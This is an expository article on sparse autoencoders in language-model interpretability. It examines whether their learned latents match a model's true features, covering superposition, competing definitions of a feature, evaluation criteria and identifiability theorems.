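# Are the features found by unsupervised decomposition the right ones? The ground-truth problem in interpretability

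## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split the internal activity of a larger network into parts. Applied to a language model, it typically yields thousands or millions of parts, many of which look meaningful. For example, one becomes active on Arabic script and another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that aims to explain how a trained network turns inputs into outputs. The method is unsupervised, meaning that researchers do not specify in advance which parts it should find. This makes it attractive for studying networks whose workings nobody understands, but it also makes the results hard to check, because there is no list of a language model's true parts to compare them with.

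### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activation. One can picture the activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, often several thousand in all.

The obvious way to decompose an activation is to interpret each of its numbers separately. Researchers call each number a neuron in layers that apply a non-linear function to each number separately. Some neurons in vision networks respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but this approach mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and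 Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied one explanation. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 perpendicular directions, but for a vastly larger number of nearly perpendicular ones. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if each feature gets its own direction and the directions overlap a little. This is superposition. ("Feature" means, for the moment, a property of the input that the network represents. A stricter definition is hard to give.)

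"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to inspect. The network was trained to compress the values of five made-up features into two numbers and then restore them. When all the features were usually present, it kept the two most important ones, on perpendicular directions, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

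Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is about 0.31, even though the neighbouring features are absent. The reading along each of the two far directions is about −0.81. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 before applying the ReLU removes the false positive readings too, but it also lowers the reading for the feature that is present from 1 to 0.69. When several features are present at once, the errors add up, so superposition works well only for sparse features, which are rarely present.

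Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features are stored on two neurons and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. To explain this, they consider a single on/off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron marks one feature and about 0.7 if it marks two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

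Behind superposition stands an assumption about how networks store features at all, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation x is a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

Here aᵢ is feature i's direction, and zᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. The features "discusses tennis", "mentions Djokovic" and "describes a decisive victory" all have a positive z, and their directions, weighted by their z values, add up to the activation. The features for cats or algebraic geometry have a z of zero and contribute nothing. The activation is linear in the features, but each zᵢ may depend on the text in a very complicated way.

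The hypothesis has several versions, some stronger than others. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the claim that activations are sums of this kind from the claim that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers can recover each zᵢ. If at most k of n features are present at once, and any method of recovering them is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough. Recovering them with weighted sums requires a number that grows nearly as k². In both cases a layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions.

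In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) also distinguish a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis (networks store some concepts linearly) from a strong one (they store all concepts linearly). The strong version is false for some models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

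### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, we can search for a set of directions that reconstructs many recorded activations, using only a few directions for each. This is called dictionary learning, and the set of directions it produces is the dictionary. An SAE does this approximately, with relatively little compute. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs to stronger classical algorithms partly because SAEs can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot use.

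Researchers first run the network over a large body of text and save its activations at one layer. The SAE's encoder then converts each activation x into one number per latent, a latent being one learned unit of the SAE:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The matrix W and the offsets b and c are learned. There are usually many more latents than numbers in the activation. The ReLU sets every negative value to zero.

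An SAE also needs a rule that keeps most latents at zero. Early SAEs used an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a chosen constant λ, to the quantity that training minimises. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number does not change when a value shifts slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty also pushes down the values of latents that should be active, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) lists among its method's limitations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the later JumpReLU design, each latent has a learned threshold below which it counts as zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes only the average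 number of active latents, so an activation that contains little information can use fewer.

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Apart from the offset, this is the formula of the linear representation hypothesis, with learned directions dᵢ in place of the unknown aᵢ. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the loss small:

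loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which a TopK SAE omits. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making every z tiny and every direction long.

For example, let the activation be x = (3.2, 1.6, 0.1), let b be zero, and let the dictionary contain d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the encoder gives latents 1 and 3 a value of 2 each and leaves latent 2 at zero. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.2, 1.6, 0). The squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.4, so the loss is 0.41.

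Latents 1 and 2 could have produced the same reconstruction with values of 3.2 and 1.6, giving a penalty of 0.48 and a loss of 0.49. An L1 penalty therefore favours latents 1 and 3, while the TopK loss is 0.01 either way and does not distinguish between the pairs. In real training, the loss is averaged over a huge number of activations and the directions also change, so other data may break the tie, but only through the same kind of loss calculation.

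Two numbers summarise how an SAE performs. L0 is the number of latents active on an input, usually given as an average; in the example it is 2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture. It equals one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. If the mean were zero, the example's error would be 0.01 out of 12.81, or less than 0.1%. Real SAEs leave much more of the variance unexplained. The SAEs trained by Templeton and colleagues had up to 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance.

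### Latents, features and concepts

Many papers, including most of the early ones, call the units of an SAE "features". Sharkey and colleagues note that "latent" has become a common substitute because "feature" has too many meanings. The distinction matters for judging SAEs. A latent is a part of the SAE, consisting of a number that varies with the input and a fixed direction. A feature is the property that researchers take the latent to represent. A concept is a property that a person can state and label.

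Latent 3450 in one of the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues responds mostly to text in Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Yet the latent stayed at zero on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent was active instead. Its correlation with a statistical test for Arabic script was 0.74. The latent therefore tracks Arabic script closely but not exactly, and these figures don't show whether the network itself has a single variable for it.

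The definition of a feature is also unsettled. One of the three working definitions that Elhage and colleagues considered counts any function of the input as a feature. This is far too broad, because "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Another counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude anything a network has discovered and people have not, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps a model predict how proteins fold. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reject a human-centred definition for the same reason.

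A feature could also be defined as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote with this definition in mind, though they admitted it is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can say how large the network must be. The later finding that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition adds to the doubt but isn't decisive, because the four-feature example still has fewer neurons than features. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

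### The missing list of true features

An SAE's loss rewards accurate reconstruction and, in one form or another, few active latents, but it doesn't measure meaning. An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents without finding any structure. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. Reconstruction would be perfect and L0 would be 1, but the dictionary would be of no interest. At realistic sizes the failures are subtler, such as several narrow latents replacing a broad one.

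The researchers who developed the SAE method knew they had no list of a model's true features to check their results against. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assumed that activations are sums of unknown "ground truth network features" and aimed to learn a dictionary with a close match to each. They worked on two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Because they could not test for these matches directly, they measured how well written descriptions predicted the latents' activity, and what happened when they edited activations along the learned directions. They also varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between L0 and unexplained variance, with no bend that would suggest a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition,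 but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

A month later, Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, for which they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They had looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory. Their main candidate was the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together. It did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and SAEs with hundreds of active latents could score better on it than sparser ones. They relied instead on reading examples, how often latents were active, reconstruction error, and toy models whose features they had built in. They stayed agnostic about whether networks are made of features or features are only a convenient description, though similar latents from two separately trained networks inclined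 them towards the former.

In 2024 researchers applied SAEs to commercial models, but they still had no ground truth to check the features against. Templeton and colleagues, who used Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, wrote that "it isn't really clear what the 'ground truth' objective is". They thought it quite likely that the model had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and they had no estimate of the total. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute, so the part of the activations that the SAE misses clearly affects the predictions. They also checked the latents against 61 hand-picked properties, but acknowledged that this test relies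 on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

The situation in 2026 is much the same. Shi and colleagues write that the features of a trained network are usually unknown and that researchers evaluate their estimates indirectly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that people nevertheless commonly read latents as features the model uses in its computation. However, the loss contains no information about what the later layers do with an activation.

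One response is to write a list of reference features by hand. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) does this with pairs of a grammatical position and a word, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. Ordinary TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations well but matched these pairs less closely than SAEs trained with the pairs as labels. This is unsurprising, since the TopK SAEs weren't trained to match the pairs. How much the mismatch counts against them depends on what the reference features are meant to represent. Reference features can represent the factors that generated the data, the variables the network computes with, or the concepts people care about, and a dictionary that recovers one of these may miss the others.

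## What would make a feature the right unit

Image classifiers provide a simple case of units that match one kind of reference feature and miss the others. Sharkey and colleagues mention models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Imagine an extreme version, a classifier that answers "fish" exactly when it detects fingers, and suppose that a decomposition of its activations yields three units. One responds to trophy scenes, in which an angler poses with a catch, one to fingers and one to fish. On most of the training photographs all three are active together, but other photographs separate them:

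| Photograph | Trophy-scene unit | Finger unit | Fish unit | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angler holding a catch | active | active | active | fish |
| Angler in gloves holding a catch | active | silent | active | not fish |
| Fish in an aquarium | silent | silent | active | not fish |
| Hand holding a phone | silent | active | silent | fish |

The trophy-scene unit matches a generating factor, because the occasion is why fish and fingers appear together. The finger unit matches the variable the classifier uses, and the fish unit matches the concept its owners care about. A researcher who scored both units against fish labels would give the fish unit a perfect score and mark the finger unit wrong on three of the four photographs. Yet the finger unit accounts for all of the classifier's answers, and removing the fish unit would change none of them.

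*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) describes a case with higher stakes. A language model that refuses a request may be responding to toxicity or only to something that often accompanies it, such as the mention of a demographic group. A refusal based on toxicity is much more likely to generalize safely to new requests.

The idle fish unit is plausible. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information a system represents from the information it uses. Neuroscientists can decode the category of an object a person sees from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

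*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) distinguishes a feature's computational role from its strength in the representation. It defines a feature as the result of applying some function to the input, the feature's role as what it contributes to the output, and its strength as the share of the variance in activations that a linear regression on the feature explains. These definitions don't tie strength to role, and of the two, an SAE's loss rewards only strength.

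A network may also use variables that nobody would have thought to list. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total passes 12. The network instead used sines and cosines, which treat numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The generating factors here are the two numbers, and the natural human concept is "the total passes 12". A latent for that concept would be easy to label and could be accurate, even though the network's method doesn't include that step.

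### Vehicle and content

Some disagreements about features arise because the word "feature" can refer to either the vehicle of a representation or its content. Philosophers use this distinction to separate, for example, the ink of a written word from its meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) applies it to neural networks. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a neuron's value or a direction in activation space. The content is what that state represents, such as a curve or positive sentiment.

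Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both vehicles and contents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, uses the word for manipulable internal objects associated with concepts of interest, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace. These objects and subspaces are vehicles, whereas a function of the input is a content. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, avoids the ambiguity by calling directions "atoms" and keeping "feature" for the content.

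Confusing a representation's vehicle with its content affects ordinary claims about features. If two latents both respond to French text, a dictionary has two candidate vehicles but one content, so the number of latents is not the number of properties represented. Two models that "share a feature" may share the content while one stores it in a single neuron and the other spreads it over hundreds. A latent that tracks French closely may not correspond to a vehicle at all, because Williams and colleagues define a vehicle as something that has the function of encoding its content and helps produce the system's behaviour.

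It is also hard to say what gives a state its content, such as what makes it represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have looked for the answer in the state's relation to inputs, outputs, training examples and other representations. Researchers who label a latent by reading the texts that activate it are in effect determining its content from inputs. Smith points out that a latent for Arabic might detect only the letters or might also be sensitive to grammar. The same label would fit both latents, although they would detect different things.

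Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence can only narrow the candidates to those that the available tests cannot tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and cannot be told apart until someone tests them with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can establish which one a direction represents.

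If a latent's meaning depends on its relations to other representations, labelling latents one at a time may be a mistake. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, discusses the holistic view that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, which a language model captures as distances between points. SAEs suggest a rival picture, in which the meaning of "king" is built from parts such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod defends the holistic view. The dispute is about what latents mean, so it could remain open even if everyone agreed on which directions a network uses.

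### Canonical units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines the kind of units many researchers had hoped SAEs would find. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (it includes all the necessary features) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

A decomposition method can have a unique solution that is still wrong. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, normally has only one solution. That solution cannot list more directions than the activation has dimensions, so it would be wrong for any network in superposition. Uniqueness also matters more for identifying the generating factors than for finding a latent for one concept. Two dictionaries that disagree cannot both be the list of generating factors,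 but both may contain a good latent for French.

How much completeness matters also depends on the purpose. Monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour requires only the features relevant to that behaviour, while showing that it contains nothing dangerous requires all of the model's features.

Atomicity is the hardest of the three to define. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the data were made by choosing a colour and a shape independently, the six are the atoms. But if a later layer's response to blue squares differs from the sum of its responses to blue things and to squares, then "blue square" is a variable in the computation, and splitting it would hide what the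 network does.

Human concepts are no better a standard for choosing the right unit. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is more or less simple than "dog". In one of the SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied, a latent for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among other parts. These three fit Max Planck equally well, so either another part or the leftover error must distinguish Einstein from him. Such an approximate decomposition shows that the latent has structure, but not that the pieces are more fundamental than the whole. Leask and colleagues concluded from their experiments that SAEs do not find canonical units, and they were unsure whether such units exist.

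### One unit for each concept

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from the purpose of explanation. If an analysis attributes a model's output to the word "Socrates" in a syllogism, the model might be responding to the name, the word's role as the subject of a premise, its place in the logical pattern or just its capital letter. The attribution may be correct and still explain little, because the unit stands for too many concepts. Zhang and Wang therefore want a dictionary to form an "atomic interpretable unit" basis, in which units and concepts correspond one to one, and they derive five criteria from this aim. The examples in the table use languages as the concepts.

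| Criterion | Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No concept has more than one unit | Two latents both track French |
| Completeness | Every concept has a unit | No latent tracks German |
| Monosemanticity | No unit stands for more than one concept | One latent tracks French and Korean |
| No dead units | Every unit stands for a concept | A latent is never active |
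| Per-input sparsity | Few units are active on any input | Thousands of latents are active on one word |

Zhang and Wang derive all but the last criterion from mappings between units and concepts. Non-redundancy requires the mapping from units to concepts to be injective (no two units share a concept), and completeness requires it to be surjective (every concept has a unit). Monosemanticity requires the mapping from concepts to units to be injective (no two concepts share a unit), and the absence of dead units requires it to be surjective (every unit has a concept). These four conditions are separate only because a real latent may stand for several concepts or for none. If every unit had exactly one concept, non-redundancy and completeness would already guarantee a one-to-one match.

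A one-to-one match also requires as many units as concepts. With fewer units, some concepts have no unit or must share one, and with more, some units are dead or redundant. Whether a dictionary meets the criteria therefore depends on the list of concepts. For example, a dictionary with one latent for each of 20 languages meets the first four criteria against a list of those languages. It is either incomplete or not monosemantic against a list of 50 dialects, and redundant against a list of five language families. Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, and they note that nobody can observe the full set for a real language model. So we can use their criteria to check whether a dictionary fits a given list of reference features, but not to decide which list is right.

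They describe the criteria as necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on what later layers do with the features. The criteria may not even be necessary if the aim is to describe the network's own variables. Hu and colleagues recount an experiment on mice, in which activity in a region present in both halves of the brain predicts the animal's next movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The two sides were partly redundant, and each could restore the other. If a language model similarly stored the language of a text in two directions, an accurate dictionary would need two latents for French, and the non-redundancy criterion would penalize that dictionary.

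Per-input sparsity has a similar limit. Zhang and Wang justify it on the grounds that nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms. That is a good reason to prefer sparse explanations, but it gives no reason to think that a network uses only a few variables at a time.

### Four outcomes

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four ways in which an SAE can succeed. Recoverability means recovering a target structure, when one is specified. Semantic interpretability means that a description of a latent makes predictions about its activity or effects that distinguish it from alternatives. Mechanistic faithfulness means that an explanation identifies computations the original model uses. Behavioural utility means success at a stated task.

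A latent that seems to track French could meet some of these criteria and not others. Researchers can't test recoverability on an ordinary language model because no one has specified the true structure. They can test semantic interpretability by checking whether the description "French text" predicts the latent's activity on new examples, including difficult ones such as French surnames in English sentences. To establish faithfulness, they need evidence that the model uses the latent's direction, for example when it chooses French words. A latent that fails that test might still be useful for sorting documents by language.

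Utility also varies with the task, because the same information can help with one and interfere with another. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast a system that strengthens language identity, to make a model answer in a chosen language, with one that removes it, so that a search can find relevant documents in any language.

Recoverability corresponds to matching the generating factors, when these are the specified target, and faithfulness to matching the network's variables. The other two outcomes both involve human concepts, but in different ways. A latent can have an accurate description but no practical use, and there may be no latent for a concept that someone needs. Sharkey and colleagues report that the second problem is common and offer several explanations. The model may not represent the concept the way people do, in which case the SAE is working as intended. The dictionary may also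 be too small, or its training data too narrow. In one study, SAEs trained on general text lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Each outcome needs its own kind of evidence. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Training an SAE and checking descriptions of its latents yields only associations. An intervention shows that changing a direction changes the output, but the edit may work through a route the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a claim about a latent's role in the model. Stronger evidence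 also includes controls for the SAE's reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways.

### Is there a true decomposition?

Researchers disagree about whether a right set of units exists. Realists think it does. Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, meaning units that cannot be separated into simpler factors, and compare them to the cells of an organism. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". They also mention the idea that networks generalise because they share computation between inputs. This supports the realist view, because a network that handles new inputs by reusing the same steps should have reusable parts. It is a good reason to expect some structure, but it doesn't show that the parts are single directions or that only one list of them is correct. In the network that learned modular addition,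 for example, the reusable parts are positions on circles.

If there is a true set of features, as realism holds, SAEs that are large enough and well tuned should converge on it. This convergence might produce a visible change in performance, like the bend that Cunningham and colleagues did not find. In 2024, Smith knew of no evidence for such convergence, even in toy models.

Williams and colleagues reject what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. They can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event or as a complicated process involving ion channels, depending on the explanation. On this view, replacing one broad latent with several narrow ones is not a failure, and researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for their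 purpose.

Mueller and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing the units used in causal analysis. Neurons are part of the network, so researchers can test them one by one without training anything else. Directions that combine many neurons often match human concepts better, but finding them requires an additional model, which may introduce its own errors. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

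The comparison with biology works best when narrow latents subdivide a broad one, and less well when two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same activations, disagree. Biologists can explain how molecules give rise to cells, whereas two conflicting dictionaries may just be two imperfect fits. Researchers could also excuse any result as "useful for some purpose" unless they name the purpose before they look at the latents. Even under pluralism, a decomposition that supports neither prediction nor intervention is unacceptable, because it is bad for every purpose on the list.

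Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that networks consist of such units. He accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis but argues against the "strong feature hypothesis", which combines the strong version with the claim that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. The two claims are independent. For example, a program that repeats a step may keep a counter of the repetitions, which has a simple role but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a network had such a counter, a latent for it could be correct and still look meaningless to anyone reading the texts that activate it.

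Smith's more radical argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular. A chess player who knows how knights move may look up a stored rule, or may have a collection of habits that together produce legal moves. In the second case there is no "knights move like this" feature to find. Similarly, AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, may prefer one move because of the outcome of the whole search, and the reason need not be in any single variable. This example is weaker evidence about language models, since Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in their weights. But it does show that a system's behaviour can depend on knowledge that no list of its variables would reveal.

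In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He now thinks the version that requires human-readable meanings never worked, because it leads to a regress. If a network understands a concept by activating a latent for it, we still have to explain how the latent understands the concept. This is a serious objection to treating an Arabic latent as an explanation of how a model recognises Arabic. It does not apply to the weaker claim that the model computes a variable for Arabic and passes it to later layers, which Smith finds more defensible but also doubts. He also reports that the strong hypothesis, or "SAE realism", has become much less common among researchers.

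For Smith, the practical question is whether researchers want to find examples of a behavior or guarantee its absence. Directions that represent deception, for example, could help them find cases of it even if much of the network's knowledge is stored in other ways. But a plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one would fail if even one dangerous tendency had no feature of its own.

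## Mathematical theory: when a sparse decomposition has only one answer

If a network builds its activations from a fixed list of features, as realists believe, we can expect an SAE to find that list only if no other list fits the activations equally well. Statisticians call this property identifiability, meaning that only one decomposition of the assumed kind fits the data, apart from trivial relabelling.

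A plain sum of directions does not have this property. Let the columns of a matrix A be the feature directions, and let z be the list of the features' strengths, so that an activation is x = Az. Then, for any invertible matrix R,

Az = (AR)(R⁻¹z)

The dictionary AR with strengths R⁻¹z produces the same activations as A with strengths z. Some choices of R only reorder or rescale the features, which is harmless. All other choices replace features with mixtures of features, and this change cannot be detected by measuring reconstruction error.

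Sparsity removes most of this freedom. If only one feature is present, z has a single non-zero entry, but R⁻¹z usually has several. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a general version of this. If R⁻¹ turns every list with at most K non-zero entries into another such list, and K is smaller than the number of features, then R⁻¹ can only reorder and rescale the entries. In practice, this helps only if the data contain enough different combinations of features to rule out the mixtures.

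### Two features in a plane

If two features have directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1) and only one is present at a time, the activations lie on two rays from the origin, and anyone can read the two directions off a plot.

Now suppose that both features are always present, in varying amounts. The activations fill the whole quadrant between the rays, and any wider pair of directions also fits them. One such pair is b₁ = (1, −0.5) and b₂ = (−0.5, 1). The activation (3, 1) equals 3a₁ + a₂ and also about 4.67b₁ + 3.33b₂. Both descriptions have two active features with positive strengths, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 could reach zero loss with either pair.

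If one feature sometimes occurs alone, counting active latents favours the right pair, because (1, 0) needs one direction from the first pair and two from the second. An L1 penalty can help even without such cases, because it favours the narrowest pair that still covers the data. That pair is the right one if the activations reach both edges of the quadrant; otherwise it is too narrow.

### An impossibility result

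Researchers working on images met the same problem earlier, when they tried to learn "disentangled" representations, in which changing one underlying factor of an image, such as an object's position, changes only one number. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no unsupervised method can guarantee this for arbitrary data.

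Their theorem shows that for any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. For example, take two independent factors that follow the standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are again independent and standard normal. The same images could have been generated from either pair. A representation that separates the first pair mixes up the second, and a method that has only the images cannot determine which pair actually generated them. The theorem also holds for distributions that a rotation would change, such as the uniform distribution. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even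 with infinitely many samples.

A suitable method can still succeed under the theorem, because real data may have structure that the method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues concluded that success requires assumptions about both the method and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

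SAEs do make such assumptions, namely that activations are linear in the features and that few features are present at once. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat every method of this kind as an attempt to identify a generative model, made up of a distribution over concepts and a rule that turns concepts into activations. Whether the answer is unique depends on which distributions and rules are allowed. A linear rule alone does not guarantee a unique answer. If the concepts are independent and standard normal, and a matrix G turns them into activations, the activations are normal with covariance GGᵀ. Replacing G with GR, for any rotation R, leaves the covariance unchanged, so the activations do not determine G. If the concepts are independent but not normally distributed, a classical theorem gives a unique answer for a linear rule.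 Sparsity can also make the answer unique.

### Classical conditions for sparse data

For sparse data, Hillar and Sommer start from the spark condition. It requires that if Az = Az′, and z and z′ each have at most K non-zero entries, then z = z′. Equivalently, no set of 2K or fewer directions is linearly dependent.

The pentagon in which a toy network stored five features meets this condition for K = 1, since no two of its directions are parallel. It fails for K = 2, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. In the worked SAE example, two pairs of latents fitted equally well for the same reason. All three directions lay in one plane, so the codes (the lists of latent values) were ambiguous even though the dictionary was fixed.

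If the condition holds and the data are varied enough, the dictionary is unique as well. To prove this for K = 1, suppose we observe each feature once on its own, and a second dictionary of the same size also reproduces each observation with a single direction. Two features cannot share a direction in the second dictionary, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. So each feature has its own direction, and the two dictionaries are the same apart from order and scale.

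For larger K, Hillar and Sommer proved that K + 1 random examples of every possible set of K features are enough. Any algorithm that reconstructs this data exactly, using at most K directions per example, must have found the original dictionary and strengths.

The number of examples sufficient for the theorem grows very quickly. With 10,000 features and K = 2, there are about 50 million pairs, so the number is about 150 million activations. With 4,096 features and K = 40, which are modest for an SAE, it is roughly 10⁹⁸. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and Hillar and Sommer saw room for improvement. But no language model's training text could contain every combination of 40 features, so the theorem as it stands does not cover SAEs.

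### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues have extended this line of work to language models. They call the result the atomic theory, and it rests on a single postulate, a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation is exactly Az, where A has M directions of length 1 and z has no negative entries and at most K positive ones. In addition,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This inequality, the lower restricted isometry property, is a stronger version of the spark condition. If z and z′ described the same activation, their difference would have at most 2K non-zero entries and A would send it to zero, so the difference must itself be zero. The constant γ adds a margin of safety, because two very different lists cannot produce almost the same activation.

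The uniqueness theorem also requires varied data. For every set of K features, there must be inputs on which no other features are present, and the strengths on those inputs must not all fall within finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. For K = 2, the pairs of strengths must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin. The data would not meet this condition if "discusses tennis" were always exactly twice as strong as "describes a victory" when the two occurred together. The condition is an idealisation of very varied data. No finite collection of texts can meet it when K is 2 or more, because finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines through the origin.

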